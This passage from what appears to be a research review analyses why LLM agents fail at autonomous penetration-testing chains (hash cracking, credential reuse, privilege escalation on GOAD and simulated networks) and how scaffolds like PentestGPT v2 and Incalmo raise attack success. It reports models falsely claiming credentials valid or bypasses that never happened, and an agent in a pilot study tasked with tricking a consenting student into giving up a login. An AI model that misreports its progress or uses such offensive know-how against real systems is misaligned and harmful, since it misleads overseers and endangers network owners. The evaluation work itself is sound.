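Traces of failed runs can show where a chain broke and why. Sometimes the agent chooses a sensible step but can't carry it out. For example, it might start a cracking program with the wrong settings. In other runs, the agent completes a step but doesn't follow up on it. It might recover a password and then never try to log in with it. Better documentation might help the agent choose the right settings, but it would do little to get the agent to use the password.

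### Two hundred failed runs

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 200 traces of failed penetration tests, 40 from each of five agent systems. The five include Happe and Cito's 2025 prototype and the original PentestGPT. The systems had attempted 104 short website challenges, 13 practice machines and the GOAD network. Two researchers sorted the failures by open coding, building the categories from the traces instead of starting with a fixed list.

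The failures fell into two main types. In a capability gap (Type A, 42% of failures), the agent works out the right approach but fails to execute it. In a complexity barrier (Type B, 58%), the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same run but can't work out how to complete the task.

| Failure | Type | Share | Invented example on the five-link chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | Capability gap | 26% | The agent picks a suitable cracking program but gives it the wrong type of hash |
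| Misread output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% | The program prints the password, and the agent takes the line for an error message |
| Context forgetting | Complexity barrier | 18% | The agent recovers a password, works through pages of other output, and no longer has the password when it needs to log in |
| Premature commitment | Complexity barrier | 16% | The agent spends its budget on one strong hash while another file holds a password in plain text |
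| Poor balance between exploring and exploiting | Complexity barrier | 12% | The agent keeps searching for files and never tries the three passwords it has |
| Broken multi-step chain | Complexity barrier | 12% | The agent logs in as a second account, then runs its next command as the first |

Most capability gaps are failures at a link, and most complexity barriers are failures between links, but there are exceptions. An agent that misreads the output of its cracking program has a capability gap, but the failure is between links because the cracking worked and the agent lost the result before the next link. An agent that commits too early to a strong hash gets stuck at a link, but this is a complexity barrier because the agent's mistake was choosing that hash.

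Context forgetting can happen even when the scaffold hasn't cut any text, because the model may overlook text that is still in its context. To measure this, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50 short instructions, such as finding a service account's password in earlier output and trying it. They padded the context with realistic tool output. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the context window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80%. Of the errors beyond the 40% mark, 42% came from ignoring earlier information and 31% from inventing tool output. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may cope better.

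Lost context may once have caused a larger share of failures. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of 195 failed trials with three language models, in which lost context was the most common cause of failure, at 74 trials (38%). Larger context windows could explain part of the drop from 38% to 18%, although the two analyses used different tasks and categories.

Deng and colleagues trace all four complexity barriers to agents' inability to judge how difficult a path is while they are on it. An agent doesn't know whether the path needs 3 more steps or 30. This explains premature commitment and endless exploration well, but it explains forgetting less well. They argue that an agent that doesn't monitor how full its context is can't predict when it will start losing information, but an agent can also lose a password without misjudging the difficulty of its path.

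### Short tasks and long ones

The mix of failures changes with task length. On the website challenges, which typically take one to three steps, 68% of failures were capability gaps. On GOAD, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% were complexity barriers. Someone who tests agents only on short tasks will therefore see mostly problems that better tools could fix, and may miss the ones that stop long credential chains.

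This pattern is to be expected, because every extra link gives the agent another result to carry forward and another choice to make. But part of it may come from how the researchers coded the traces. They treated an agent's earlier successes with its tools as evidence of a complexity barrier. A two-step task leaves little room for earlier successes, so short runs rarely provide this evidence, while long runs nearly always do. The tasks also differ in more than length, since attacking a website takes different skills from moving through a Windows network. A cleaner test would be to add links to one kind of task and check whether the mix changed.

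The overall split depends on which tasks the traces came from. Deng and colleagues sampled proportionally across the three benchmarks but don't give the numbers. Website challenges make up 85% of all the tasks. If they had supplied 85% of the traces, capability gaps would account for at least 58% of the failures (0.85 × 68%), not 42%. The sample must therefore have contained a larger share of long tasks than the full set does, so the separate figures for short and long tasks are more useful than the overall one.

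Deng and colleagues tested their idea of a capability gap by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked. Its success rate on the website challenges rose from 27% to 38%. The documentation helped, but it fixed only about 15% of PentestGPT's failures on those challenges, far short of the 68% that the researchers say better tooling resolves. The documentation may have left many gaps unfilled, or agents that got past one obstacle may have run into another, which would mean that some traces had more than one fault.

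### Results that go unused

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found similar problems between links in the chain when they read DeepRed's traces by hand. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Files on their attacking machine lasted for the whole run, but the agents rarely saved intermediate results there and often redid earlier steps. Some agents kept repeating the same failing commands or started over several times.

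Other DeepRed agents gained access to an ordinary account, then searched for the flag without first raising their privileges to root. They had completed several steps correctly but treated access to that account as the end of the chain.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that basic tool use is not the main obstacle for these agents, which agrees with the 200-trace study's results on longer tasks. But they give no counts for these patterns, and their observations seem to come from the 60 traces they labelled by hand, which cover only three models.

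Agents also skip testing whether a recovered secret works. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports that models made 104 false claims across 27 runs on GOAD, working from a direct prompt without the paper's own scaffold. In 30 cases, a model declared a credential valid because it had the right format, without trying to log in with it. In seven others, a model took an "access denied" message as proof of a barrier, then claimed to have bypassed it in a step that never happened. An agent that makes such a claim early in a chain may base all its later steps on access it doesn't have.

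*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain that closely resembles the five links. On a Windows network, agents had to find an archive file, recover its password using a word list, and reuse the password to act as a local administrator. They then had to gain the rights of the network's top administrator, read a protected file and clean up. A security expert had divided the work into ten tasks, which the agents received in order.

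| Model | Tasks completed in its best run | Where it probably stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 10 | Gaining the top administrator's rights |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 10 | Gaining the top administrator's rights |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 of 10 | Finding a shared folder it could write to |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 of 10 | Reusing the recovered password |

*The stopping points assume that the agents completed the tasks in order.*

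If that assumption is right, all four models recovered the password in their best runs. The test made this fairly easy by supplying a custom word list. Gemini 3 Pro then had the password but could not use it to gain access, even though this was the next task in its instructions.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun et al., 2026) examines why runs on this chain and a simpler nine-task chain got stuck. Five language models read each trace and chose the main cause. For Gemini 3 Pro's run, four of the five chose poor recovery, meaning the agent had useful evidence of what was going wrong but didn't change its approach.

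The judges repeatedly found agents assuming that a credential for one account would also work for another. When the login failed, the agent switched tools but kept the assumption, so its commands could all be well-formed and still have no chance of working. Across both chains, the judges cited an unsupported assumption in 88 of their 145 judgements and a prerequisite that the agent had not met or checked in 73. Five judges read each of the 29 traces, so several judgements can describe the same failure.

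The judges also found the opposite problem in one run on the simpler chain, where Claude Opus 4.5 collected credential material but never managed to use it. The older agents on hackingBuddyGPT's machines had often done much the same.

The software around the agent can also be partly at fault when a chain breaks. In each setting, the judges thought it had contributed in at least 72% of their judgements. Both chains use a second copy of the same model to decide whether each task has succeeded, and this copy sometimes accepted weak evidence. For instance, it might decide that a program was working only because the program had started. The agent would then move on to the next link without the result it needed from the previous one.

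### Stuck at a link

An agent can waste a large share of its tokens on a step it can't complete. On Mamun and colleagues' simpler chain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned its own route and tried 15 times to get an administrator's credentials, without success. The task used about 260,000 tokens, a fifth of the run's total.

Claude Opus 4.5 also failed to get those credentials in a run it had planned itself. It switched to guessing passwords, found another way in, and read the protected file. It completed 19 of its 20 planned tasks, and the one it missed didn't matter because a failed step doesn't break a chain if the agent can find a way around it.

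Many smaller errors at a link do no lasting harm either. In one run, an agent took nine attempts to get a program working on a target machine, mostly because its commands were malformed. It succeeded after 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens. Counting failed commands would make this agent look much worse than one that made a single wrong assumption and never recovered.

Chains can break when an agent has to guess passwords. In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three agent systems on ten practice machines released in early 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They attribute some failures to their own system writing password-guessing scripts, a repetitive task that uses many tokens and that they would rather leave to specialised tools. In a demonstration outside the main evaluation, they did this step themselves because they considered it too slow and expensive for the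 agent.

They also found that models favour well-known attacks. On one machine, their system tried a series of popular methods but never the unusual one that would have worked. This may explain why DeepRed's agents did best on challenges that followed a common pattern, breaking into a website and then gaining higher privileges, and worst on those that needed less familiar steps. An agent that has learned mostly from common cases will tend to commit to common methods too early.

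A newer model can also fail to obtain credentials it needs. On one of Liu and colleagues' defended networks, GPT-5.5 broke in, gained root, and opened a route into the second of three segments. It then failed to obtain one service's credentials from another service and did not complete the attack. This could be a failure at a link, if the agent looked for the credentials and couldn't extract them, or between links, if it never realised they were there.

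### More than one cause

The shares in the 200-trace study add up to 100%, so each failure seems to have received a single label, but many failures have more than one cause. Li and colleagues coded 56 failed runs by hand, allowed several labels per run, and assigned 74 in total. Planning errors appeared in 29 runs, execution failures in 21, giving up early in 12, forgotten clues in 10, and failed searches for information in 2. Limiting each run to one label would have left out 18 of the 74.

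Fixing one problem can also make another look more common. Li and colleagues' system stores clues outside the model's context. Only 1 of its 17 failed runs involved forgetting, compared with 9 of 39 for the other two systems. But 9 of its 17 failed runs involved an execution failure, compared with 12 of 39 for the other two. Li and colleagues suggest that their system got far enough to reach the harder technical steps. If so, its higher share of execution failures doesn't mean it was worse at execution.

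The first real error in a trace often comes before the last visible one. For example, if an agent miscopies a hash and gives up on the account, the end of the trace may show only a long search for other files, which looks like a poor balance between exploring and exploiting.

The way a run ends is an even weaker guide to why it failed. *Reveree* (2026) records how 852 failed runs on reverse-engineering tasks ended. Half ran out of budget, a quarter ended when the agent gave up, and only 4% ended because of a tool error. But OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while a Claude Sonnet model ran out of budget in 95% of its own. The paper finds that the agents failed mostly because they couldn't understand the details of the program. Codex seems to have stopped when it ran into this difficulty, while Claude kept going.

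One approach is to set a rule in advance. *Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed agent traces, counts the first unsuccessful subtask as the failure and ignores errors that the agent corrected itself. This rule catches an early mistake that ruins everything after it, but it could still pick the wrong moment if the first failed subtask was unnecessary, as the missing credentials were in Opus 4.5's successful run.

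Lohrasbi and colleagues instead asked their judges to separate the visible symptom, its immediate cause and the root cause. For example, the symptom might be a rejected login, the immediate cause that the agent used the wrong account name, and the root cause that it never recorded which account the password belonged to. This is closer to what a designer needs to know, but it requires more interpretation. In the main comparison, at least four of the five judges agreed on the main cause for only 12 of 23 traces, and nobody compared the judges' answers with human ones.

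*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) concludes that the main limit in its stalled runs was how the agent chose a theory and committed to it, not whether it had kept the earlier evidence. Even careful readers can have trouble telling these two problems apart. In one run, the agent went back to a recording of network traffic and analysed it again as though it had never seen it, which looks like context forgetting.

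Deng and colleagues used two human coders, who worked independently and then settled their differences by discussion, but they don't report how often the coders agreed before that discussion. DeepRed's raters agreed fairly well, but they were judging whether an agent had reached a checkpoint, which is easier than judging why it failed. If 16 of the 116 complexity barriers had been coded as the other type, the two types would have been equal in number. Context forgetting leads premature commitment by only four traces, so their order means little. The same team then built a new agent, PentestGPT v2, around this division of failures, which is another reason for independent coders to repeat the work.

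The study's traces come from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Its breakdown of failures pools all four models, so readers can't check whether GPT-5 forgot things less often than GPT-4o. All four are much older than the Astra models that completed Zero Energy.

Failures become harder to study as agents improve. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, an older system stalled in some runs, but the newer system succeeded in every run included in the comparison. The newer system stalled on a longer target, but only in exploratory runs outside that comparison.

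## Is the weakness in planning or in carrying out a plan?

Traces can suggest whether an agent planned badly or carried out a good plan badly, but careful readers often disagree about which. An experiment that changes only one part of the system can give a firmer answer. Researchers have given agents a ready-made plan, replaced small commands with larger actions, and added software that helps with planning and memory. Each change improved results, which suggests that agents have had trouble with both planning and execution. In several cases, fixing one problem exposed the other.

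### Supplying the plan

Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, tested a small language model built into a web browser. The model had to find a password, use it to unlock an archive, and pick out the one file that held a credential. It succeeded in 60% of trials when given an open-ended instruction to recover any credentials, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a checklist of finished steps.

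Under the open-ended instruction, the model could usually carry out each step but made mistakes in choosing the next one. It repeated unnecessary actions or failed to use a credential it had already found. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model can reliably carry out a plan it is given but can't reliably make its own.

Even with the plan, the model failed in nine of 50 runs, mostly in execution, so "reliable" seems slightly too strong. In seven of the nine, it misread the password and kept repeating the step, which used up too many of its 20 allowed steps. It had the right password by the end of all seven runs, so a higher limit might have raised the number of successes to as many as 48. In the other two, it chose the wrong file.

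This experiment also changed three things at once: the model got a plan for what to do next, a checklist of its progress, and a new goal that specified the exact credential to find. Any of these could account for most of the difference. The strength of the result depends on how many trials the 60% is based on. With ten trials, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 20% of the time, compared with about 3% for fifty trials.

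In May 2026, Mamun and colleagues compared three levels of help on their two Windows-network chains. At the first level, the agent received an expert plan with an ordered list of tasks and a completion check for each. At the second, it received some background on the network and wrote the task list itself. At the third, fully autonomous level, it received only the goal and a few facts about its starting point, and had to map the network before planning.

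| Model, on the simpler chain | Expert plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | – |

*Tasks completed in each model's best run. In the last two columns, the agents decided how many tasks to plan.*

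Three models completed the whole chain with the expert plan. Without it, only Opus 4.5 reached the goal, in the run described earlier where it worked around its one failed task. The expert plan also reduced token use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with about 129,000 tokens when it had the plan, but used 1.25 million in its autonomous run and never got the final access.

The percentages of tasks completed are harder to compare, because an agent that splits its work into many easy tasks can score well without getting far. The best runs also don't show how much results vary. Sonnet 4.5 completed more tasks in its autonomous run than with its own plan and the extra background, which is hard to explain except by luck or differences in the plans.

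The expert who wrote the plan also knew the network and which route would work, while an agent on its own had to discover both. An agent can plan sensibly with what it knows and still fail because it hasn't found the right information. The experiment therefore shows the value of a correct route, but probably overstates how much of the agents' difficulty comes from poor planning.

Models often failed to complete a chain even with a correct route. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek stalled early on the simpler chain, although errors from the service hosting DeepSeek contributed to its low score. On the harder chain, no model completed more than six of the ten tasks in the expert's plan. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is often carrying out and verifying the steps, rather than forming an abstract plan.

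Their own examples only partly fit this conclusion. Some agents struggled to keep a program running on the right machine, which is clearly an execution problem. Others carried on as if they had a credential, even though every attempt to obtain it had failed. That looks more like losing track of state, and a task list can't prevent it unless something stops the agent from moving on too soon.

### Taking bigger steps

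Another way to separate planning from execution is to let a model choose what to do while ordinary software does it. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) tested this on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One reproduced the network of the credit bureau Equifax from a public report on its data breach. A second network directly tested credential chaining, because each machine held credentials for another. The goal was to steal data on nine of the networks and to reach industrial equipment on the tenth.

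The team first had Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro use raw commands, with five attempts on each network. No model reached the full goal on any network. Only Sonnet 3.7 made partial progress, copying 11 of 25 files on a network where machines held each other's credentials.

The team then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that replaces raw commands with five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. The models write short programs that combine these tasks, and conventional software works out the commands. Other parts of the toolkit store facts about the network, suggest possible routes, and maintain access to machines. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, compares the toolkit to a translator between the model's intentions and the commands.

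With Incalmo, models achieved at least part of the goal on nine of the ten networks and all of it on five. A later version of the paper expanded the test to 40 networks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of them with Incalmo and on only three with raw commands.

Singer and colleagues used a lenient definition of success, counting a network if the agent obtained at least one important asset, such as a key data file, in at least one of five attempts. Sonnet 4 with Incalmo obtained at least one in all five attempts on 28 networks, but it obtained every important asset on only nine, with all five attempts combined. This is still a very large improvement over raw commands, since the agent without Incalmo never obtained more than 24% of the assets on any network.

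To find out which part of the toolkit mattered, the team removed or replaced its parts.

| Change to Incalmo | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the high-level tasks with 19 predefined low-level ones | 10 | No success with any of ten models |
| Stop the model from consulting stored facts and suggested routes | 10 | Success on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model |
| Have Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out all five kinds of task | 3 | No success |
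| Have Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out only moves between machines | 3 | Success on all three |

The low-level tasks included reading a file and exploiting a particular known flaw. The toolkit already had working code for these tasks, so the models didn't need to write their own commands. The models still failed completely, which suggests that planning many small steps was too hard for them even when the toolkit handled much of the execution.

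The experiment in which Sonnet 3.5 carried out the tasks also suggests that the weakness is in execution. The planner could still choose from the five high-level tasks, but it never succeeded when Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all of them. The team limited Sonnet 3.5 to ten interactions per task, so a higher limit might have helped. The model did well enough when it handled only moves between machines, which suggests that small weaknesses became serious when they combined.

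Incalmo's bigger steps also reduce the number of decisions a model has to make, so they don't perfectly separate planning from execution. If an agent makes each decision correctly 95% of the time, it has about a 13% chance of making 40 decisions without a mistake, but about a 66% chance of making eight. A model can therefore seem to plan better with Incalmo just because it makes fewer decisions.

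Singer and colleagues also read the logs of their best system that used raw commands. On the networks they examined, 47% to 90% of its tasks were irrelevant, and it used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of the relevant ones. Planning therefore seems to be the larger weakness, though the share of irrelevant tasks probably overstates it. The researchers had a reference solution and counted a task as relevant only if a successful attack required it. An agent on an unfamiliar network can't know beforehand which services have a flaw, so some of its "irrelevant" tasks were probably sensible exploration.

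Incalmo handled execution in software, and the failures that remained were mostly in planning. Sometimes the model obtained one important asset and stopped, although it could have queried the toolkit for more routes. On the three networks it never solved, it needed to scan again from inside, but it didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan's results depend on where it is run. In the browser study, by contrast, the failures that remained after the model was given a plan were mostly in execution.

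Mamun and colleagues object that Incalmo hides important difficulties by delegating them. A real intruder has to recover from malformed commands and broken tools, and a test that removes those problems can't measure how well an agent copes with them. The toolkit may also suit these networks particularly well, because the same team built both. Singer and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about what models can plan with reliable help than about what they can do alone.

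### Adding planning and memory

PentestGPT v2 leaves execution to the model but gives it better tools and more help in deciding what to do. Deng and colleagues designed it around their theory that agents fail on long chains because they can't judge the difficulty of a path. The scaffold calculates a difficulty score for each path the agent might follow:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

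All four quantities run from 0 to 1. H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled against its estimates for the other open paths. E is the average strength of the evidence along the path, where a credential that has worked counts as 1.0 and an unconfirmed guess as 0.3. C is the share of the context window in use. S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the path, adjusted so that a few results don't push it to 0 or 1.

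The agent attacks along that path if the score is below 0.3 and gathers more information first if it is above 0.6. Between those values, the language model decides. The scaffold drops a path that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts but can reopen it if the agent later finds a credential that might help.

Suppose an agent is trying to crack a hash, with H and E both at 0.5 and C at 0.4. With the usual form of the adjustment, S starts at 0.5 and the difficulty is 0.48. After three failed attempts, S falls to 0.2, but the difficulty rises only to 0.54. Both difficulty scores are in the middle range, so the model still has to decide what to do. Repeated failure can't cause a path to be dropped unless the other signals are also bad.

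The scaffold organises the model's judgement but still depends on it, because the model also estimates how many steps remain. In a small study with GPT-4o, these estimates were wrong by an average of 4.2 steps, a large error for a chain of five to ten. The order of the estimates was more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (a perfect ranking would score 1). This is why the formula compares paths with each other instead of using the raw estimates.

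PentestGPT v2 keeps its paths in a tree outside the model's context. To choose the next one, it calculates

priority = promise + √2 · √(ln N / n) − 0.5 · difficulty

Promise is the estimated chance that a path leads to a successful attack, N is the total number of actions so far, and n is the number taken on that path. The middle term favours paths the agent has neglected, which makes it less likely to use its whole budget on one idea, a common failure in the 200-trace study.

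A separate database holds the machines, services, credentials and open sessions the agent has found. The scaffold adds to the model's context only the entries relevant to the current path. This may be the most useful part of the design for a credential chain, because the agent doesn't lose passwords.

Deng and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time to a plain agent. All four versions used GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, which lets the model reason longer before it acts.

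| Version | Website challenges solved | Practice machines solved, out of 13 | GOAD machines taken over, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools were the most useful addition on the short website challenges but made no difference on GOAD's longer attacks. Planning and memory each let the agent compromise one more GOAD machine, which fits the theory that long chains depend more on them. But each gain is only one machine, and the order of the additions could have affected the results. Nobody tested external memory without tree search, so memory alone might have produced much of the gain.

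PentestGPT v2 also switched approaches sooner. On the 13 practice machines, it took an average of 5.1 steps before trying a different approach, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. On one machine, the original made 47 failed attempts to crack a hash and got stuck. PentestGPT v2 also failed to crack it, but then looked for another way to log in and found one.

A good difficulty score can also mislead the agent. PentestGPT v2 failed to solve only one practice machine, which required attacking a custom protocol with no public documentation. It identified the right service but dropped that path as too difficult after three failed attempts. The score couldn't distinguish a dead end from an unfamiliar problem. On GOAD's fifth machine, the agent identified the right attack but ran out of tokens before carrying it out, so a better plan would not have been enough.

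Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT v2 took over four of the five GOAD machines, compared with at most two for earlier systems. With both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode, it took over the same four machines in all three trials. However, the final comparison leaves out Happe and Cito's 2025 prototype because of its specialised Active Directory tools. In Deng and colleagues' earlier tests, the prototype had taken over two machines with several older models, more than any other system. It might have done better with the newer models too.

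The team also claims that difficulty assessment reduced complexity barriers from 58% to 27% while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. These figures make sense if 27% is a share of the original number of failures, in which case 31% of the failed runs would have become successes. If it were a share of the remaining failures, capability gaps would have had to rise from 42% to 73%. The claim appears in the paper's introduction without a breakdown by system or model, so the step-by-step comparison above is better evidence.

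Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested five additions in September 2025 that cover much of the same ground:

- a memory shared by all parts of the agent
- messages between those parts
- rules for using a tool only when the situation calls for it
- plans that change after errors
- monitoring of events as they happen

They found that the additions significantly improved agents built from several modules, particularly on complex tasks with many steps.

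In the tests without the additions, agents often repeated work because one module had no information about what another had already done. Splitting an agent into a planner and several specialists can therefore create a memory problem that a single loop doesn't have. Some of the benefit of shared memory and messages may come from fixing a problem the scaffold created.

This study is weaker evidence about current agents because it used older models, including GPT-4, and people had to step in during some tasks. For example, the system AutoAttacker needed 20 human interventions on the Active Directory tasks. Huang and colleagues also found that every system failed every task that involved intercepting live network traffic, because the agents couldn't react quickly enough to events. These failures reflect problems with execution speed and access as much as planning.

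### Better scaffolds or better models?

Deng and colleagues argue that complexity barriers persist regardless of the model, so agents need better planning software. In their tests, PentestGPT v2 beat four older systems with every model they tried. Thinking mode raised most scores on the website challenges by 6 to 10 points, but the gap between PentestGPT v2 and the older systems remained.

Incalmo offers some support for this view. Small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on nine of the ten original networks with the toolkit, while larger models with raw commands succeeded on only two. In that comparison, the toolkit helped more than a larger model did. But the models were from 2024 and 2025, and the toolkit handled most of the execution.

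Deng and colleagues also argue that many older scaffolds only compensate for temporary weaknesses in the models, such as small context windows, and become less useful as models improve. Their evidence that the systems are converging is fairly weak. On the website challenges, the five systems scored from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the gap between the best and worst narrowed only from 12 points to 9. On the 13 practice machines, they say the range narrowed to seven to eight machines solved with GPT-5, but Happe and Cito's prototype still solved only four.

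The plain agent from their ablation is better evidence. With GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, it solved 54% of the website challenges and took over two machines on GOAD. The four older systems, using the same model, solved 50% to 61% and took over one or two machines. With this model, the older systems' elaborate designs therefore added little or nothing to a simple loop, although PentestGPT v2 added a lot.

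AISI's results more strongly challenge the claim that planning failures persist whatever the model. With the same simple scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, while the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten runs. Mythos Preview evidently avoided or recovered from enough planning mistakes to finish a long chain without a tree search or a difficulty score.

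The Last Ones is a safer comparison than Zero Energy, although Zero Energy looks like stronger evidence because GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every run. AISI's description of its scaffold as simple comes from the earlier work on The Last Ones. For Zero Energy, AISI says that a better scaffold could improve the results, which suggests that it didn't use the most elaborate one possible but doesn't establish that the scaffold was equally simple.

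Even on The Last Ones, the results don't show that the newer model improved specifically at planning. It might have made fewer execution errors, or recovered from them with fewer tokens. AISI's large token budget can also partly make up for poor planning, because an agent can explore several bad routes and still finish. PentestGPT v2 ran short of tokens on GOAD, where a typical run cost $28.50, compared with about $85 for a full run on The Last Ones with an Opus model.

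AISI didn't compare its simple loop with PentestGPT v2 on the same range, so its results don't show whether a planner would have helped the newer models finish more often or for less money. The two sets of results also cover different models. The newest ones Deng and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all older than the first model to complete The Last Ones. Both groups could be right about the models they tested if a planner made a large difference for the older models and matters much less for the newer ones.

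The evidence lacks a test of an older and a newer model, each run with a simple loop and with PentestGPT v2, on the same range and with the same token budget. If the planner helped both models about equally, that would support Deng and colleagues' view that it supplies something models lack. If it helped only the older one, the newer model has probably learned to do much of the planning itself.

This would take many more runs than evaluators usually do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%, they would need about 42 runs with each scaffold for each model, or 168 in total. At about $85 per run for the older model and $425 for Mythos Preview, the earlier rough estimate, the runs would cost around $43,000. Checking whether the planner helps one model more than the other would take even more runs. Evaluators would also need a range that the newer model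 sometimes fails. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy, so a planner could make it faster or cheaper there but could not raise its completion rate.

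## What do these chains show about long-horizon planning in general?

Software projects and scientific studies, like credential chains, involve many dependent steps. Whether an agent that can take over a simulated network can also complete those tasks depends partly on why agents fail on long tasks. The simplest explanation is that a small chance of error at each step adds up.

### How small errors add up

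Under the simple formula from the section on scoring, an agent that succeeds at each of n steps with probability p completes them all with probability p^n. At 90% per step, the agent would complete a five-step chain 59% of the time and a 32-step chain 3% of the time.

An agent that can recover from failures does much better. Suppose it notices 80% of its failures and retries each of those steps once, again with a 90% chance. Its success rate per step is then

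0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972

| What the agent does after a failure | Success per step | Five steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 59% | 3% |
| Notices 80% of failures, retries once | 97.2% | 87% | 40% |
| Notices 80% of failures, retries until it succeeds | 97.8% | 90% | 49% |
| Notices every failure, retries once | 99% | 95% | 72% |

Noticing every failure helps an agent more than unlimited retries, because an agent doesn't retry a step it wrongly thinks it has completed. On GOAD, for example, models declared credentials valid without trying to log in, though a single attempt would have exposed the mistake.

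Real steps are not independent, though. A retry does little good if the agent repeats the assumption that caused the first failure. If retries succeed only 30% of the time, the agent in the second row completes 32 steps in 8% of runs instead of 40%. An early mistake can also ruin the steps that follow. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot study in which an agent had to trick a student, who had consented to the test, into giving up a university login. The agent began a run of more than a hundred actions by researching someone else with the same name, and it based its message on what it found.

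Dependence between steps can also raise the completion rate. Suppose the agent understands the network correctly in half its runs and never fails a step in those, but succeeds at each step only 80% of the time in the other half. Its success rate on the first step averages 90%, yet it completes all 32 steps in about half its runs. We therefore can't infer how reliable the individual steps are from a completion rate unless we also know how failures cluster.

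### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether success per step stays constant when a model has no planning to do. Each model received a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the facts, so only execution could go wrong.

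They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant success rate of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to fail that often.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the team added more wrong answers to the record. They call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of errors with more errors. Very large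 models handled the length well but remained vulnerable to the errors.

Thinking mode removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without thinking mode, which fits PentestGPT v2's gains from external memory. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

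This protection may not fully apply to credential chains. The thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, presumably because they could add up the words again from the beginning. An agent deep inside a network can't easily repeat its earlier work, so it has to rely on its record of which password belongs to which account, and a wrong entry can still mislead it.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in every 10,000 additions. An agent with that error rate per step would almost never fail a 32-step chain, so a real chain must be difficult for reasons other than its length. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing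 well on long real tasks.

Their result does explain why progress on long tasks can look sudden. If p stays constant and the agent can't correct itself, the longest task it completes with probability s has about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps when p is 99% and 138 when p is 99.5%. Half a percentage point would hardly be visible on a short test, but here it doubles the length of task the agent can do.

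### Measuring tasks in human time

Step counts from different tasks aren't comparable, so METR, a research non-profit, measures task length by how long skilled humans take. It defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed on 50% of attempts. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

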